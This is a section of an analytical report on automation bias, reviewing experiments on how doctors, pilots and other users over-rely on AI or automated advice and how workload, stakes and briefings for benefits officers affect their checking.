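*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from X-rays and short case histories, with advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on a par with experts in the field.

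Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human (p = .001). The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between the two sources. Radiologists also marked wrong advice down by about a point, compared with 0.4 points among the other doctors. But the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

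| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Doctors who rejected neither | 28% | 42% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 50% | 62% |
| Right diagnoses rejected | 10% | 25% |

*(The last two rows are calculated from the published shares and from the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice, taken as 40 and 38 percentage points.)*

These figures correspond to a *d*′ of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the other doctors, with fairly similar override thresholds (0.65 and 0.50). Radiologists were therefore much better at telling wrong advice from right, but they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead, so the experiment is a better measure of overriding than of diagnosis.

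The introduction may also have meant different things to the two groups. To a radiologist, "on par with experts" means that the source is about as good as she is, while to an emergency doctor it means that the source is better than he is. Nobody varied that wording, so its effect is unknown.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

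| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were less affected, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Moderate experience made little difference. However, nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

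*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which an AI's false alarms misled very experienced readers less than others. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without the AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, probably by three people, so other experts might well have done worse.

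The type of output may also explain the difference. A false alarm on a brain scan points to one place, which an expert can look at and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a judgement about the whole image. This explanation would fit *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, which reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong outputs.

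### When experts don't look, or look and are persuaded

The doctors in these experiments had to respond to advice on every case. Pilots often have to notice a problem when the automation gives no alert, and experience may not help them do so. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a typical error of omission, a pilot lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot has given no warning, although the altimeter shows the drift.

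An experienced pilot knows what the altimeter reading means, but that knowledge helps only if he looks at the altimeter. Years of flying may have taught him that silence nearly always means nothing is wrong. The experienced officer in the first table might learn the same about unflagged files. If she believes that only 1% of them contain an error, which is below her break-even point of 2.2%, she leaves them closed, although she would catch 90% of the errors if she opened them. The study of pilots does not establish this explanation, because experienced pilots also differ from beginners in other ways.

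Pilots also follow wrong instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Mosier's team in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which people follow the system without checking evidence that contradicts it, from *strong* automation bias, in which they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. Task expertise should help less against the weak form, because people need a reason to look at the evidence before they can use their expertise to judge it.

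Specialists who check the evidence behind an AI's answer can still be misled if that evidence seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and write answers with citations. The doctors judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

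The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, and a doctor who has begun to doubt her own answer may be readier to see support for the other one. The researchers tried to limit this by reminding the doctors, above every rating, to judge the citations separately from whether the answer was correct. The numbers are also small and come from only one system. Still, they are a reason to warn experts that a citation can appear to support a wrong answer, which is more specific than saying "the tool makes mistakes".

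### Confidence in oneself

An officer whose figure differs from the tool's has to decide which to believe. Lee and Moray (1994), who studied operators of a simulated industrial plant, proposed that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Two officers might both believe that the tool is right 90% of the time, but the one who thinks she is right 95% of the time would keep her own figure, while the one who thinks he is right 70% of the time would accept the tool's. A questionnaire about trust in the tool would not distinguish them.

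Both officers are acting sensibly if their beliefs about themselves are correct. But if the first officer is really right only 80% of the time, she will override many correct outputs, and what the manager says about the tool's accuracy may not change that unless it makes her trust the tool more than herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (He et al., 2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on an AI too little. A tutorial helped them judge themselves better and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among people who underestimated themselves.

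The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people overrode an AI too often because they overrated their own information, supports the same conclusion. By contrast, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were less confident in their ratings than their more experienced colleagues, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. They were also the most likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category. Lee and Moray's account predicts this, but the inexperienced radiologists also knew less, so their low confidence may not have been the cause.

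New officers who underrate their own judgement may therefore need to hear that the tool makes errors they can catch, while those who overrate it may need to see their own error rate. Their manager could have each officer assess 20 audited files without the tool, then show them their score beside the tool's. Twenty files give only a rough estimate, since an officer who is right 80% of the time could easily score 13 or 19, but that is enough to reveal a large misjudgement of their own accuracy.

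### Knowledge of AI

If people accept wrong outputs because they don't understand how AI fails, teaching them about AI should help. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had already completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate an AI's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three patients.

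| | Error-free recommendations | Errors for three of six patients | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The two groups' reasoning scores differed by 14 points overall. If the groups did equally well on the three patients whose recommendations had no errors, the difference comes entirely from the other three patients, where it would be 28 points.

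The training did not make these doctors immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had received it. The paper attributes the difference between the groups to automation bias, but that may not explain all of it. For the three patients in question, one group got wrong recommendations and the other got right ones, so even a doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation lacked the help that doctors in the other group had. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

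Other evidence on AI literacy is thin. Gaube and colleagues found that neither doctors' self-reported knowledge of AI nor their attitude to it significantly predicted who would always fall for wrong advice. Zhou and colleagues found that prior knowledge of AI changed how their risk cards affected people's confidence, which is not the same as reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI. The added benefit could come from accepting more right answers, without getting better at rejecting wrong ones.

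People may also have learned about AI from older tools. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, noted that many radiologists had bad experiences with earlier computer-aided detection software, which the researchers thought might make them distrust a new AI. An experienced officer who remembers a useless fraud detector may likewise expect far more errors than the new software makes, while a colleague who has never used such a tool can rely only on the introduction. The manager can ask about earlier tools before the briefing and explain how the new one differs.

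### Experience with the tool

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63 students, researchers and professionals about an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, which requires a person to approve its work at several stages. After using it briefly, 22 of them (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They were stating an intention, and some might still check when their own names were on the review.

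Far more data exists on how people use Claude Code over time. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. By default, it asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions, and can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the AI), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

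Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the software run and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests that interruptions may also increase because experienced users are better at recognizing when to step in. If so, they monitor less often but choose better moments to do it.

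Part of the increase could happen without anyone becoming more skilled. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are. Doubling the use of auto-approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, which matches the observed increase. (This calculation treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, which is only roughly right.) Anthropic doesn't give separate interruption rates with and without auto-approval, so it is unclear whether the real difference is that large.

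The figures are also compatible with growing complacency. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Suppose a new user's tasks need 6 interruptions per 100 turns and she makes 5 of them, while an experienced user's tasks need 15 and he makes 9. He interrupts more often, but he misses six needed interruptions and she misses one. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

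Finally, the users who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users use auto-approval. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share who use auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits.

A second report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at how well users know the task rather than how long they have used the tool. It covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for experts and 4% for novices. Novices' troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures do not clearly show that experts step in more effectively, because Claude's rating partly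 depended on whether the user tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. Some users may therefore have been rated as experts because they recovered well from the tool's errors.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and know which turns contained errors. They could insert the same harmless errors in a user's tenth session and her five-hundredth, and see whether she catches more or fewer in the later one. In the plant simulation by Bahner and colleagues, people who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly afterwards, so whether officers learn to check more or less thoroughly may also depend on how many errors they happen to meet in their first months.

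### What novices and experts need to hear

An introduction for new officers should include a checking procedure that lists which documents to open, in what order, and what to compare. It should also show several of the tool's real errors and point out the signs that revealed each one, because a new officer may look at a duplicated pay slip without noticing the problem. It should also explain whom to ask when an officer's figure differs from the tool's and the officer isn't sure which is right. Otherwise an officer with little self-confidence will probably accept the tool's figure.

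Experienced officers don't need most of this, and may stop listening if the briefing begins with how to read a pay slip. They need information they can't get from their knowledge of benefits, such as which documents the tool does not read and how many errors auditors have found in files it cleared. The number of errors matters particularly for them if, like the experienced pilots, they are more likely to miss errors when the tool flags nothing.

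Several medical experiments found that less experienced people accept more wrong advice. This evidence is fairly good, though some of the experiments were very small and all used artificial conditions. The evidence that experience increases errors of omission is much weaker and, in this report, comes from one aviation study. None of these studies tested different introductions for novices and experts, so the advice on what to tell each group is an inference from the kinds of mistakes they make.

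Few offices have enough officers to test fully whether an introduction affects new and experienced officers differently. With ten planted errors per officer, as in the earlier calculation, an office needs about 56 officers to detect that an introduction lowers over-reliance by 20 percentage points. It needs about four times as many, or 224, to detect that the reduction is 20 points larger among new officers than among experienced ones. A smaller office can still count the planted errors that each group misses, separately for flagged and unflagged files, and change the briefing for the group that misses more.

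## How workload, time pressure and stakes change the effect

Two officers with the same experience can hear the same briefing and check quite differently because one has 20 files to get through and the other has 200. An officer with a heavy workload can believe a warning and still make no extra checks. Checking also becomes more disruptive during the day, because the more the officer with 200 files checks, the more urgent the work she has to put off.

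Rare errors also discourage checking. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who never misses an error will still find nothing in 98 of every 100 checks. Those checks feel like wasted time, and they lower her estimate of the error rate. Suppose her manager told her the rate was 10%, and she learns by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05. There is a 36% chance that she finds no errors in her first 50 checks. If that happens, her estimate drops to 0.8%, which gives her good reason, as far as she knows, to stop checking.

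### Several tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work in a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to notice any malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the automation detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

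People who also had other tasks to do detected far fewer of the automation's failures after about 20 minutes if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied, so the failures were evidently easy enough to recognise. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

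The reason varying reliability helped is less clear. People's estimates of the average error rate don't easily explain it, because some of the people whose automation had constant reliability used a version that missed many malfunctions throughout. Perhaps people with constant reliability learned what to expect and saw little point in looking again, whereas the others had to keep looking to find out how good the automation was at that moment.

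If so, a single accuracy figure could encourage complacency by leading people to think that the tool is equally reliable all the time. A manager who knows that the benefits software makes more errors in the weeks after a rule change should tell the officers which weeks those are. However, Parasuraman and colleagues varied the automation, not what they told people about it, so a sentence in a briefing may have a weaker effect.

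More work does not always lead people to use automation more. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) studied automation that people could choose whether to use. In a simulated warehouse, they used it about equally often at two levels of workload. In a task about detecting hostile ships, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a third experiment, people's own sense of their workload influenced their use of the automation. A manager who wants to know when officers will stop checking should therefore ask how busy they feel as well as count their files.

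### Too little time

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests can give misleading results if the share is too low. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had 10 seconds per image, shown by a countdown.

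The experts relied on the AI slightly more when the countdown put them under time pressure. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their first estimate toward the AI's without the countdown and 54% of the way with it (p = .017). For example, an expert who first answered 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it. This extra reliance was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

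Rosbach and colleagues also looked at whether experts could tell if tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. This happened equally often with and without the countdown. The 7% differs from over-reliance as defined earlier because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right.

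In another 29 estimates, an expert changed from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, so harmful changes slightly outnumbered helpful ones on this question. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next. Nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure that variation.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the 38 harmful changes more severe, because the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But each condition had only 19 of these changes, so by a rough calculation, the countdown's true effect could be anywhere from reducing the average error by 4 points to increasing it by 21.

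Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which it did and one by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied on automation less when time was short. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Rieger and Manzey's aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they would have done better to accept all its outputs. A warning about errors could widen this gap. For example, an officer with no time to open the pay slips can act on the warning only by overriding outputs that look odd at a glance.

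In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested time pressure and financial pressure on the same people. Their 302 American participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and gave a final one. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, and nobody told participants how accurate it was. They normally earned 50 cents for a right answer. For a third of the reviews, they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds, and for another third, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Depending on their group, they saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with highlighted words or with a written explanation.

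People took about 20 seconds per review when they had a 30-second limit, and about 30 seconds when they had no limit. With the limit, they were slightly less accurate and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Haduong and Smith attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, and one participant reported simply following it in the timed part. But in the two groups that saw explanations, people also became less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Greater reliance alone would have made them switch more often, so they seem instead to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong.

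The evidence for these changes in reliance is weak. In Haduong and Smith's statistical models, pressure significantly predicted people's final accuracy but did not significantly predict either measure of reliance. Each person saw only four wrong AI answers under each kind of pressure, and could abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one only if their first answer was right. People are right about such reviews only 55% of the time, so each person had about two chances to do this under each kind of pressure.

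### Difficult cases

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments that varied the reliability of an aid and the difficulty of the task. In the first, 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or to an ellipse. Each student did one session without an aid, one with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and one with an aid that was right 50% of the time. Students were less accurate when the aid was wrong than when it was right, by 8 percentage points on difficult shapes and 4 points on easy ones. The second experiment, with 36 other students, mixed the aids in random order and found a significant gap only for difficult shapes.

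These gaps probably understate the harm. The researchers excluded four students from the first experiment who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes, taking this as a sign that they were not engaged in the task. But people who rely heavily on a good aid would also score this low, and they are the most important people to include in an experiment on over-reliance.

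A student can see at once that the aid is wrong about an easy shape, but looking again at a difficult one may not help. In the second experiment, the better aid also improved accuracy only on difficult shapes, so the aid was most useful and most harmful in the same cases. Telling officers to "be careful with difficult files" is therefore risky, because they may override the tool where they most need its help. It is safer to tell them what evidence they need to decide a difficult file, or who else can decide it.

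The way a manager describes the work may also affect how much people rely on the tool. In a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues, described in the same paper, people used an automated aid more when the task was labelled difficult, whether or not it was. When tasks with that label also carried a higher reward, people relied more on themselves. A manager who introduces a batch of files as "difficult and very important" may therefore encourage officers both to use the tool more and to rely more on their own judgment.

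### Higher stakes

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile because catching an error saves more. Haduong and Smith's experiment raised the stakes with a financial penalty, which increased the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

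The extra effort probably achieved little because people are so bad at recognising fake reviews. If a person can barely tell a wrong output from a right one, looking at it for longer does not help, however much money is at stake. When the pay slips contain the answer, reminding an officer that a wrongful cut could leave a family unable to pay its rent may lead her to find more errors. If the file lacks the evidence she needs, the same reminder may only make her slower and more anxious.

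The penalty for a wrong answer was also the same whether people had followed bad advice or rejected good advice, so it gave them a reason to be careful but no reason to avoid one mistake more than the other. In a benefits office, one mistake can do more harm than the other, so whoever introduces the tool should say which is worse. Staff who are told that "a wrongful cut does more harm than an overpayment" have a reason to question proposed cuts more readily than proposed increases. A general statement such as "these decisions matter" doesn't give them that reason.

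High stakes may also reduce the influence of how a tool behaves. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality* reports an experiment on automation etiquette, or how considerately software treats its user, for instance whether it interrupts. People worked with automation with good or bad etiquette, and the researchers made the task more or less critical by changing its subject and instructions. Bad etiquette could increase reliance and automation bias. This improved performance with the most capable automation, which was 80% reliable, but it also made people feel busier and less confident in themselves.

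Etiquette affected performance and confidence more when the task was less critical. Perhaps people pay less attention to a tool's etiquette when a mistake would be serious, but the more and less critical tasks also covered different subjects, which may explain the difference. The workload result shows that a tool's presentation can itself add to the load. Software that keeps urging an officer to finish her reviews may tire her into accepting more often.

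### Tasks without one right answer

People may form different impressions of equally accurate tools depending on whether the task has one right answer. Adding up pay slips does, but deciding whether a claimant's explanation is believable often doesn't. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied people who reviewed a system's outputs and, in some groups, corrected them. The system was right 80% of the time throughout.

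In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed images in which the system had drawn boxes around faces. Some only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also had to delete and redraw boxes. People in all groups thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who redrew boxes were more likely to say it had got worse.

In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had most influenced each classification. Some people could replace these words with their own choices, a more subjective kind of correction. This time, people thought the system became *more* accurate over the three rounds, whether or not they gave feedback.

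Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting objective errors lowers trust but giving subjective feedback does not. The first claim depends on their earlier study, because the type of feedback made no significant difference to trust ratings in any of these three experiments. The second is uncertain because they compared subjective and objective feedback across separate experiments that also differed in other ways. People may remember a box around a tree simply because it is an obvious mistake. Feedback also can't explain why people who gave none thought the text system was improving.

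A benefits office can still expect officers' belief in a stated accuracy figure to change differently for sums and for subjective decisions. Officers who keep correcting obvious mistakes in sums may come to think the tool is less accurate than the manager said, while officers who read its plausible reasons all day may come to think it is more accurate. For subjective decisions, the office also needs to agree on what counts as an error before it can state an error rate or plant errors. It could ask several experienced officers to judge the same files separately and use only the files on which they agree.

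### Hundreds of approvals a day

When people have to approve hundreds of outputs and nearly all are right, acceptance can become routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the tool's permission prompts, though it does not show how many of those acceptances were wrong.

A reviewer might receive 200 outputs a day, of which 2% are wrong. She would accept 196 of them, or 98%, if she caught every error, and all 200 if she never looked at any evidence. A manager looking at the acceptance rate could easily overlook this difference of four decisions a day.

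Checking all 200 outputs at 2 minutes each would take 400 minutes and find at most 4 errors, leaving the reviewer 80 minutes of an eight-hour day for all her other work. If she has only 100 minutes for checking, she can check 50 outputs. She could choose them at random, or she could use a risk flag, such as a low confidence score, that marks 50 outputs containing 60% of the errors.

| Outputs checked | Time | Errors found, at most | Checking time per error found |
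|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 400 minutes | 4 | 100 minutes |
| 50 at random | 100 minutes | 1 | 100 minutes |
| 50 with a risk flag | 100 minutes | 2.4 | 42 minutes |

*(Expected numbers for a reviewer who notices every error in the outputs she checks.)*

An introduction that only gives a higher error rate cannot help her much, because she has no time for more checks. An introduction that tells her about the risk flag helps her find more than twice as many errors in the same time. It also makes checking less discouraging, because she finds nothing on about 9% of days when she uses the flag, compared with 36% when she checks at random.

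The stakes determine whether even the flagged outputs are worth her time to check. About 4.8% of them are wrong, just below the earlier break-even rate of 5% for errors that take 50 minutes to fix. If a missed error does 100 minutes' worth of harm, the break-even rate falls to 2.5%, so checking flagged outputs is worthwhile but checking random ones still isn't. Both rates assume that she catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks, which may be too hopeful when errors are this rare.

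The 150 unflagged outputs contain an average of 1.6 errors a day, and a reviewer who checks only flagged outputs will never see them. She also won't notice if an update to the tool makes the flag useless. She could instead check 40 flagged outputs and 10 random unflagged ones each day. She would then find an average of about 2 errors a day instead of 2.4, but over 20 working days she would check 200 outputs that she would otherwise have ignored. If the flag still works, she should find two or three errors among those 200. If she finds eight, the office should test the flag again.

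These calculations assume that people use a risk flag equally well whether or not they are busy, which the experiments on workload do not establish. Parasuraman and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* varied the demands of the work but not how the tool was presented, so their results only suggest that the same introduction would have different effects under different demands. Haduong and Smith varied both, by combining explanations with time limits and penalties, and so did the experiment on etiquette and criticality. But neither study gave people different introductions under different workloads.

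An office can make that comparison itself by running its planted-error test of two introductions on both quiet and busy days. If one introduction helps only on quiet days, the manager should give officers time for a fixed number of checks rather than repeat the introduction more forcefully in a busy week. In the example, this means taking 100 minutes of other work off the reviewer's day.
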